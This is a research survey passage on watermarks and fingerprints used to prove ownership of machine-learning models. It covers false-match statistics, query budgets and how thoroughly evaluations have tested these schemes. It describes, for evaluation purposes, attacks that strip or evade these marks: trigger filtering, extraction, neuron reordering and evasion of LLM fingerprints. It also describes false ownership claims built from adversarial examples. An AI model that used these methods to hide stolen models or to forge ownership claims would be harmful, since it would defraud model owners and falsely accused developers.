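Measuring the false-match rate directly takes far more models than most researchers can train. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), which tests marks in images, sound and video, calculates that showing the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,688 independent sources with no false matches. By the same calculation, 30 unmarked models with no false matches rule out only rates above about 12 percent. Trying 100 keys on each model gives 3,000 results, but these are not independent because they come from only 30 models.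 To support a claim of a much lower rate, the owner has to rely on the fitted curve or on labels drawn at random.

Independent language models may agree for reasons other than theft, such as shared training text or similar architectures. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) therefore measures the agreement of a set of independent models and sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above their average. *The Shape of Ownership* estimates the false-positive rate separately for three base models and uses the highest.

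A judge could also use known copies to set the threshold. Liu and colleagues compare three thresholds: the highest match rate among independent models, the lowest among copies derived from a marked model, and the average across both groups. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, these were 1.8, 64.0 and 32.9 percent, respectively. The copies that Jia and colleagues extracted on that dataset had an average watermark success rate of 18.74 percent. A judge would recognise a copy with that rate under the first threshold but not under the other two.

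### How many queries the owner needs

Confidence protects independent models from false accusations. The owner also cares about power, the probability that the test detects a real copy. Both improve with more queries. Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries, the fewest for which they trust the normal approximation, give 95 percent confidence if the watermark success rate is above 23 percent. At a success rate of 18.74 percent, the owner needs just under 100 queries.

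These figures assume that the copy answers every trigger itself. Suppose instead that the adversary filters the queries. The classifier has ten classes, the filter catches a share $q$ of the triggers and answers them at random, and 58 percent of the remaining triggers get the prearranged answer, roughly the rate that entangled watermarks reached after extraction on clothing images. The match rate is then

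$$p_1=0.10\,q+0.58\,(1-q)$$

The number of queries needed to distinguish $p_1$ from $p_0$ is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. Isolation Forest caught 92.82 percent of the triggers, which gives $p_1=0.1345$ and

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.300+0.842\times0.341}{0.0345}\right)^2\approx 510$$

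The table repeats the calculation for both filters from Jia and colleagues and for the stricter false-match rate, always with 80 percent power. The row without a filter uses exact probabilities because the approximation is inaccurate for so few queries.

| Filter | Triggers caught | Match rate | Queries for 95% confidence | Queries for a false-match rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
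| None | 0% | 58% | 7 | 24 |
| Isolation Forest | 92.82% | 13.45% | about 510 | about 2,500 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 99.93% | 10.03% | about 5 million | about 25 million |

Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor both catch more than nine triggers in ten, but only Isolation Forest leaves the owner with a feasible test. The number of queries the owner needs is inversely proportional to the square of the share of triggers that get through. Local Outlier Factor lets through about a hundredth as many triggers as Isolation Forest, so the owner needs about ten thousand times as many queries. This number is also very sensitive to small errors in the catch rate. Jia and colleagues report a catch rate of 99.93 percent for Local Outlier Factor, with a spread of 0.03 percentage points. Moving the rate by that much changes the number of queries from 5 million to between 2.4 and 15 million.

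The owner could not send five million triggers even if queries were free. Fashion MNIST has 7,000 pictures in each class, and an owner who stamps a mark on pictures from one class would soon run out. Sending the same picture again gives the owner no new evidence if the adversary always gives it the same answer.

The calculation also assumes that the filter catches working triggers as often as those that don't work. If every trigger that passed Isolation Forest worked, about 155 queries would be enough.

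The copy should be compared with an independent model behind the same filter, which would match the target label on 10 percent of triggers. Independent models without the filter often give that label far less often, so a service that answers triggers at random would stand out from them after a few dozen queries. But this would show only that the service filters unusual inputs, which an honest company might also do. An adversary could avoid standing out by answering flagged queries with an independent classifier.

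The threat model should specify the owner's query budget as well as the adversary's. Against Isolation Forest, an owner recognises the copy four times in five with 510 queries, but only about one time in four with 100. The budget depends on the price of a query, any limit the service sets and how many triggers the owner is willing to reveal to the operator.

### Honest mistakes

A falsely accused company can lose its reputation and spend a good deal of money on legal fees. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate, for example with new queries, other kinds of evidence or a third party, rather than as a final decision. It also notes that a stricter threshold reduces false accusations but lets more copies escape detection.

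A stricter threshold doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *SWAP*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied soft prompts, which are small sets of learned numbers that adapt a large model to a task. They drew two non-overlapping samples from one collection of pictures and trained a soft prompt on each. They applied three tests that look for traits nobody planted, and all three wrongly identified one prompt as a pirated copy of the other. One test gave false-match probabilities of about one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand, and the other two found a complete match.

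The two prompts had learned similar features from similar data. The tests could rule out coincidence but not this innocent explanation. Prearranged answers drawn at random are safer in this respect, because an independent model is unlikely to produce them, however similar its training data.

### Owners who cheat

That protection depends on the owner drawing the answers at random. The security game assumes this, since its owner always uses an honest key. Liu and colleagues consider an accuser who wants to claim a model that nobody stole.

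Their attack uses adversarial examples, because an image altered to mislead one classifier often misleads others in the same way. The accuser proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a classifier of its own, plus several others to practise on.
2. It alters a hundred pictures until all these classifiers tend to give the same wrong answers. No pixel changes by more than 16 steps out of 255, so people can still see what the pictures show.
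3. It registers the pictures and the wrong answers as its trigger inputs.
4. It waits for a competitor to release a model for the same task, then demands an ownership test.

The competitor's model makes many of the same mistakes, so it appears to have the watermark. In the hardest case for the accuser, the two sides used different network architectures and separate training data. On CIFAR-10, the independent model still matched 94.3 percent of the false triggers made for Adi and colleagues' scheme and 69.3 percent of those made for entangled watermarks. Making the triggers took about 14 minutes, excluding training for the practice models. An accuser could claim a classifier with 86.3 percent accuracy even though their own had only 75.0 percent.

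Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. They knew nothing about its architecture or training data and made their triggers with a model trained on public photographs of celebrities. The service's outputs matched about 68 percent of the triggers, enough for a successful claim under each of the five watermarking and fingerprinting schemes that use triggers of this kind.

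False claims succeeded against every scheme tested under the averaged threshold. Under the strictest threshold, which is based on the worst-matching copy, they failed only against the "blind" watermarks hidden in ordinary pictures. That threshold was 100 percent for those watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a thief could escape an ownership claim by changing the stolen model's response to a single trigger.

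Any threshold high enough to reject the false ownership claim would also reject the true one. The false triggers for entangled watermarks worked on 69.3 percent of attempts, while genuine ones worked on only 18.74 percent in the extracted copies that Jia and colleagues made. The formula for the false-match rate doesn't help distinguish the claims either, because the accuser chose its triggers by looking for answers on which independent models agree.

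### Safeguards and their limits

As a safeguard, an owner can time-stamp a cryptographic commitment to its model and trigger inputs. If a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model, the dates show whose came first. The time stamp also stops an accuser from studying a competitor's model and then inventing triggers that match it. But owners need a trusted party or a blockchain to record the dates, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a time stamp. Their own attack still works against time-stamping, because the accuser makes its triggers before the competitor's model exists.

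Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, found the same weakness in tests that compare the answers of two unmarked models. Their accuser registers unusually easy pictures, which every good classifier labels correctly and with high confidence. In one test on pictures of dogs, this reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, which is below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

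Shao and colleagues propose that the owner commit to a fixed signature and alter the test pictures until the outputs of the owner's model match it. This leaves the accuser less freedom, and they report that it stopped every false claim while still recognising every real copy. It is doubtful that fixing the answers would also protect watermarks, because Liu and colleagues' false claims also succeeded against DAWN, where a keyed hash determines each wrong answer.

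A trusted judge could check the trigger inputs by training several independent models and rejecting any claim whose triggers would mark all of them as stolen. But an accuser could use repeated disputes to extract the judge's models, then make triggers that mark the competitor's model as stolen but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The judge must also be able to train comparable models. They trained an independent CIFAR-10 classifier in 18 minutes, but few courts could pay to train even one large language model.

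Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers and hand them to the owner before the owner embeds the watermark. The owner then has to involve the judge in every model it releases, even though most will never be disputed, and the judge becomes another party that could leak the key. The method doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. Customers could sign their queries to prove that the owner hasn't altered them, but an accuser could defeat this safeguard with the help of a dishonest customer.

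Shao and colleagues point out that the law doesn't yet have mature provisions for a verifier of this kind. Without one, developers would have to protect themselves, for example by training their models to resist adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the match rate for false triggers fell from 94.3 to 32.5 percent. The innocent model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3 to 83.1 percent, and Liu and colleagues say such models take 3 to 30 times as long to train as usual. The 32.5 percent match rate was still above the averaged threshold of 29.0 percent for Adi and colleagues' scheme, so a judge who used that threshold would have upheld the false claim.

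## What it shows when the named attacks fail

Suppose an owner has set a sound threshold, and outlier detection and model extraction have both failed against the watermark. To conclude that the watermark is secure, the owner has to accept four premises:

1. These two attacks are the strongest that an adversary could use.
2. The evaluators ran both at full strength and fitted them to the watermarking scheme.
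3. The adversary they assumed is at least as able as a real one.
4. They measured success properly.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate a defence. One can prove a lower bound on its strength, or attack it and obtain an upper bound. Let $w(\mathcal{A})$ be the watermark success rate that remains after an attack $\mathcal{A}$, counting only attacks that leave the copy useful. The real strength of the watermark is the lowest value over the set $\mathbb{A}$ of all possible attacks, but an evaluator can only measure the lowest value over a list $L$:

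$$\min_{\mathcal{A}\in L}w(\mathcal{A})\;\ge\;\min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathbb{A}}w(\mathcal{A})$$

Adding an attack to the list can lower the triggers' measured survival rate but never raise it. If 90 percent of the triggers survive every attack on the list, the share that would also survive attacks outside it could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent.

### How complete the lists have been

Lee and colleagues checked whether the designers of eleven watermarking schemes had tested them against six attacks: fine-tuning, extraction, pruning, outlier detection, planting a second watermark and forging trigger inputs. All six already existed when the designers published their schemes. Ten of the eleven papers covered at most three, and one covered none. Three papers tested outlier detection, and only the paper on entangled watermarks tested extraction. When Lee and colleagues ran the attacks themselves,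 every scheme failed against at least two, even though the adversary did not know which scheme it faced. Their criteria favored the adversary, so some of these watermarks would still have supported an ownership claim.

Lukas and colleagues carried out a larger check in 2021, covering eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers and 29 ways to derive a copy. The 29 included known removal attacks, methods that nobody had yet evaluated as removal attacks, and the team's new attacks. The adversary knew the scheme but not its settings.

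A scheme can look weak only because the evaluator chose poor settings for it. Lukas and colleagues therefore let both sides choose. Let $V_{ij}$ be the copy's accuracy if attack $j$ defeats the watermark with settings $i$, and zero if the attack fails. The owner chooses the settings that minimise the adversary's best result:

$$\min_i\max_j V_{ij}$$

A scheme is robust if this value is zero, meaning that at least one choice of settings withstands every attack. None of the eleven schemes met this standard on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

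No single attack defeated all eleven schemes on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning defeated all eleven on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as an exception. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, which trains the copy on less confident labels, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. An evaluator who ran the two steps only separately would have missed this.

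Extraction was the most effective kind of attack overall, but most of the designers had not said whether their claims covered it. Attacks designed for a particular kind of watermark often did worse. For example, Neural Cleanse often lowered the success rates of backdoor watermarks without bringing them below the threshold.

A list of known attacks can also miss a very easy one. The DeepSigns scheme stores its mark in the activations of particular neurons. If an adversary reorders the neurons in a layer along with their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the owner can no longer read the mark. This attack, which Lukas and colleagues designed for their study, requires no training data.

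### Whether the attacks ran at full strength

Even when designers tested the right attack, they did not always test a strong version of it. The designers of eight of the schemes Lee and colleagues studied had already tested fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 55 marked models without using any knowledge of the schemes, the watermark success rate fell below 80 percent in 36 of them and below 10 percent in 19. They report that some schemes failed against attacks their designers had tested, but they give the number as six in one place and five in another.

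The "blind" watermarks of Li, Zhang and colleagues are an example. The best detector their designers tried had an AUC of only 0.65, so the triggers seemed well hidden. But Lee and colleagues built an autoencoder filter that, on an equal mix of triggers and ordinary pictures, was 89.4 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94.75 percent on handwritten digits. They conclude that the original test was naive. However, they tested their own reimplementation of the scheme, which may have hidden the logo less well than the original.

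Some of the earlier evaluations were right. Non-adaptive pruning lowered the success rate below 80 percent in only seven of the 55 models, which agrees with the designers' reports.

### Ten language-model schemes

In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes for language models. Eight plant a mark in the model, and two look for a trait that it already has. Earlier evaluations had mostly covered harmless changes, such as a customer fine-tuning the model or giving it different standing instructions. Nasery and colleagues considered a host that serves a stolen model to paying users and tries to avoid recognition. They made four assumptions:

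- The scheme is public, and the adversary can run the algorithm that generates triggers.
- The adversary does not know the random choices that the owner made when using it.
- The adversary cannot run another language model of the same quality.
- The adversary has the model's weights and can study or change them without limit.

They designed their attacks around weaknesses that several schemes shared, and measured the percentage of triggers that no longer identified the model. This evasion rate was between 94 and 100 percent for nine schemes and 65 percent for the tenth. The attacks usually lowered the model's average score on four standard tests by no more than about a tenth. The perplexity filter described earlier was the attack used on three of the schemes.

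Most of these figures come from the conditions most favorable to the adversary. For EditMF, a scheme that teaches a model facts about invented novels, the evasion rate was about 95 percent on a Qwen model but about 70 percent on a Llama model. The summary gives a rate of 100 percent for FPEdit, but the rate was about 90 percent when the owner accepted the prearranged answer anywhere in the reply, and the attack reduced the model's usefulness by almost a tenth.

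The result can depend as much on how the owner checks replies as on the attack. Against the scheme Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack stopped 80 percent of triggers from working if the reply had to begin with the prearranged text, but only 38 percent if the owner looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. A stronger attack stopped 87.5 percent even under the keyword rule. A designer who tested only the simplest attack with the keyword rule might have reported that the watermark had survived.

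An owner can sometimes still detect copying when the evasion rate is high. The scheme with the 65 percent rate teaches a model to favour certain words when it answers questions about one field, such as health. Nasery and colleagues count a query as successful for the owner if its $p$-value is below 0.01. An unrelated model should pass this test on about one query in a hundred, but the attacked model still passed on about 35. If the $p$-values are sound and the queries are independent, 35 passes in a hundred are overwhelming evidence of copying. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine queries, though the adversary might then learn which field the owner was asking about and block questions on it.

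The assumption that the adversary has no equally good model favours the owner. It makes sense if the thief stole the model for lack of anything comparable, but some companies accused of distillation develop strong models of their own. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier attacks all considered a single model, and studies a host that combines several. A scheme that withstood every attack by Nasery and colleagues could still fail against such a host.

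These results assume that the adversary has the weights. Someone who can only query the owner's model would have to make a copy before running most of these attacks, and the copy may be less useful or may already have lost the watermark. Nasery and colleagues also tested mainly chat models, rather than models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

### Later schemes and how their designers tested them

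Nasery and colleagues recommend that triggers look like ordinary queries, that the model not be conspicuously confident about the prearranged answers, that the ownership test not depend on exact recitation, and that discovering one trigger not reveal the others. Some newer schemes follow parts of this advice. *KinGuard* (2026) replaces fixed pairs of triggers and answers with a body of knowledge that the model is taught and the owner can ask about in different ways. This mark survived fine-tuning on three public datasets better than the older schemes did, and it withstood random deletion of 5 or 10 percent of the characters in each query.

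*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that its mark survives fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). These results are useful to an owner whose licensed customers adapt the model, but they are evidence of robustness, not security.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* tests LLMPrint against adversaries with three levels of knowledge. LLMPrint uses prompts that make a model prefer one word to another. An adversary that knew the prompts and the words could retrain the model and escape detection completely. An adversary that knew the method and its settings but not the words was much less successful. When the adversary knew only the general algorithm, the owner still recognised nearly all the models. With only one of these tests, a paper could make LLMPrint look broken or almost unbreakable, depending on what the adversary knew.

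*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* tests an adversary who knows half of the key's triggers and trains the model to answer them normally. The success rate of the leaked triggers gradually fell to zero, while that of the secret triggers stayed at or above 70 percent in one version of the scheme and 80 percent in another. The watermark can therefore survive a partial leak if the owner still has enough secret triggers for a test.

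*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) makes its method public and keeps only its test inputs secret. It recognises a model by how its internal state changes from layer to layer, which is a trait that nobody planted. The adversary makes its own test inputs and fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evade}}$$

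where the first term keeps the model useful, the second pushes its internal states away from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. Stronger attacks reduced the similarity on the owner's secret inputs only slightly. This is better evidence than survival of ordinary fine-tuning, because the adversary aims directly at what the owner measures. It still covers only one way of choosing the substitute inputs and one way of retraining the model.

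### The case for listing attacks

Anyone with a watermarked model and some computing power can run a list of attacks, but nobody has proved that a watermark in a large commercial network withstands every adversary. Running such lists is also how Lee and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues found the weaknesses described above. Both groups planned to publish their code so that designers could run the same attacks.

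The evidence from a failed attack depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the watermark was weak. Suppose that 5 percent of new schemes are secure, which is not especially pessimistic after two studies in which all eleven schemes failed. A thorough list would break 90 percent of the insecure ones, and a short list would break 30 percent. If a scheme survives, the probability that it is secure is

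$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.10}=0.34\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.70}=0.07$$

for the thorough and the short list respectively. Surviving the thorough list raises the probability from 5 to 34 percent, while surviving the short list hardly changes it. Nobody knows the true rates, but the calculation explains why an evaluator should report how often the same attacks, with the same effort, have broken other schemes.

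One can also argue that a watermark need not be unbreakable, as long as it makes theft cost more than it is worth. To support this argument, the evaluator has to report the cost of the cheapest successful attack, not just that some attacks failed.

Lukas and colleagues report that, on a processor rented at 43 cents an hour, honest training on ImageNet cost \$43 and copying the model by transfer learning cost about \$10. They conclude that the price of computing is unlikely to deter anyone. A shortage of suitable images would be a more serious obstacle to this attack.

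### Definitions that cover every adversary within a bound

Cryptographers define security against every adversary with limited resources, rather than against a list of attacks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) does this for watermarked classifiers. The owner, Alice, trains a classifier $f$ and prepares a set of queries $\mathbf{x}$. Bob receives $f$, including its weights, and later the queries, and returns answers $\mathbf{y}$. He may use $f$ however he likes.

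Let $\text{err}(f)$ be the share of ordinary inputs that $f$ gets wrong, and $\text{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ the share of the queries that Bob gets wrong. $\epsilon$ is a small permitted error. $S_A$ and $S_B$ limit the size of Alice's and Bob's computations, measured in elementary logical operations. Stated informally, a watermark must have four properties:

- **Correctness:** $\text{err}(f)\le\epsilon$, so the marked classifier does its job.
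- **Uniqueness:** there is a Bob of size $S_A$ who gets $\text{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\le2\epsilon$. He stands for an honest developer who trained a model without using $f$.
- **Unremovability:** every Bob of size $S_B$ gets $\text{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})>2\epsilon$.
- **Undetectability:** no Bob of size $S_B$ can distinguish the queries from randomly drawn ordinary inputs much better than by guessing.

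Alice recognises a copy without prearranged answers, because it makes too many mistakes on her queries, which an honest model answers correctly.

The definition covers every attack within Bob's limit, $S_B$, instead of listing specific attacks. Unremovability covers extraction if Bob can extract a new model from $f$ within that limit. Undetectability covers every outlier detector within the limit, including those not yet invented. The definition also covers combined attacks, because Bob can run any sequence of steps that fits within $S_B$.

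Bob's limit $S_B$ has to be smaller than Alice's limit $S_A$. Otherwise, Bob could train a classifier as the honest developer does and make few mistakes. Unremovability requires every Bob of size $S_B$ to make many mistakes, so no watermark could satisfy it. The definition therefore excludes an adversary that has the resources to train its own classifier.

Uniqueness gives honest developers less protection than its name suggests. It guarantees that at least one way of training a model independently leads to few mistakes on the queries. A company that honestly trained its model another way might still look guilty because its model makes many mistakes.

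Głuch and colleagues prove that at least one of three things exists for every classification task that a computation of size $S$ can learn. The first is a watermark, but only against adversaries whose size grows more slowly than $\sqrt{S}/\log S$. The second is a defence that either answers a sender's queries mostly correctly or detects an attack. The third is a "transferable attack", a set of queries that look ordinary but cause errors in every model that a computation of size $S$ can produce. Such queries would be useless for an ownership test, because they would also cause errors in models that were not stolen.

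The theorem does not determine which of the three exists for a task such as sorting photographs. It also limits the adversary to very little computation. If honest training takes $S = 10^{12}$ operations, $\sqrt{S}/\log_2 S$ is about 25,000. The theorem concerns growth rates and does not give an exact limit for a single model, but any real thief could perform far more than 25,000 operations.

Głuch and colleagues also construct tasks for which they prove that a watermark exists. They measure a task's difficulty by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. Alice needs computation proportional to $d/\epsilon$, and the proof covers adversaries of size $d/100$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and constant factors left out, Alice needs ten thousand times as much computation as the adversary. Głuch and colleagues prove that, for the same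 kind of task, a defender with enough computing power can withstand every attacker, so a larger adversary could defeat the watermark.

### Certified watermarks

A certified watermark comes with a proof about a real network, but the proof covers a narrower range of attacks. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example for models that generate pictures from text. The scheme trains the generator so that its pictures look normal but a private classifier assigns them to the wrong class, for example cat instead of dog.

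To test a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains its weights and adds random noise to them many times. It generates pictures with each noisy version and counts how often the private classifier returns the prearranged class. If this happens significantly more often than with an unmarked model, the authority declares the suspect a copy.

The noise is what makes the proof possible. Suppose that a fraction $P$ of the noisy versions give the prearranged result. An adversary then changes the weights by a distance $r$, measured in multiples of the noise level. Because the noisy versions before and after the change overlap, the new fraction cannot be lower than

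$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P)-r\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If $P$ is 99 percent, a change of $r=1$ leaves at least 91 percent, $r=2$ leaves at least 63 percent and $r=3$ leaves at least 25 percent. The certified radius is the largest change for which the guaranteed result still exceeds the threshold. Cert-LAS combines several such bounds and adds more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most.

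Inside that radius, it doesn't matter how the adversary chose the change or how much it knew. Qi and colleagues also tested their watermark without the noise. After 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on each of four image datasets, the test still detected it at least 98.7 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. A small deliberate change to the weights then reduced the detection rate to zero. With the noise, the detection rate was still 96.5 percent after a change four times as large. An evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning would have approved both versions.

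The guarantee does not cover model extraction. An extracted copy starts from different weights, possibly in a different architecture, so its distance from the owner's model may be very large or meaningless. Outlier detection is irrelevant because the authority runs the weights itself and can leave out the adversary's filter. The guarantee therefore depends on the authority getting those weights. Qi and colleagues cite similar certified watermarks for classifiers by Bansal and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues, which also cover changes to the weights up to a certain size.

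### A threat model for one classifier

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier that recognises twenty diseases from photographs of leaves with 92 percent accuracy. The company's watermark key is a set of 1,000 trigger inputs, each labelled at random with one of the twenty diseases. The table gives a complete threat model for this watermark and compares it with an evaluation described only as "we tested outlier detection and extraction".

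| Item | The leaf classifier | "We tested outlier detection and extraction" |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's goal | Sell a copy's answers without recognition; it makes no rival claim of ownership | Blank |
| Access | The owner's interface, which returns only the winning label | Blank |
| Knowledge of the scheme | Everything except the key | Blank |
| Knowledge of the key | None at first; later, all queries from three earlier ownership tests | Blank |
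| Data | 100,000 unlabelled leaf photographs and 5,000 with correct labels | Blank |
| Queries | One million, spread over 20 accounts | Blank |
| Other models | A public pretrained network, which reaches 88 percent after training on the 5,000 labels | Blank |
| Computing | Half the owner's training time, plus 15 percent more computation per answer | Blank |
| Permitted steps | Extraction, further training, pruning and filtering, in any order | Two attacks named; no order or combination |
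| Effort | Two months for specialists to fit the attacks to the scheme | Blank |
| Tolerated loss | 4 percentage points for the whole sequence | Blank |
| Ownership test | 200 unused triggers, sent through the copy's interface | Blank |
| Threshold | 28 matches out of 200 | Blank |
| Success for the adversary | The test recognises the copy less than 95 percent of the time | Blank |
| Safeguard against a dishonest owner | A third party draws the labels and records the key before release | Blank |

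The numbers depend on one another. The adversary can reach 88 percent accuracy without stealing anything, so it has no reason to accept a copy that loses more than 4 points. An independent model would match about 10 of the 200 triggers and would match 28 or more slightly less than once in a million tests. A copy has to give the prearranged answer to about 19 percent of the triggers to be recognised 95 percent of the time. Four tests use 800 of the 1,000 triggers, so the claim would have to change if the company wanted to test ten suspects.

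The short statement would be true whether the evaluators sent 5,000 queries and used a standard detector for an afternoon or sent a million and worked on the attack for two months, and whether the copy lost 1 point of accuracy or 20. With the table filled in, another group can look for an attack that succeeds within its limits, and if it finds one, the company's claim is false.
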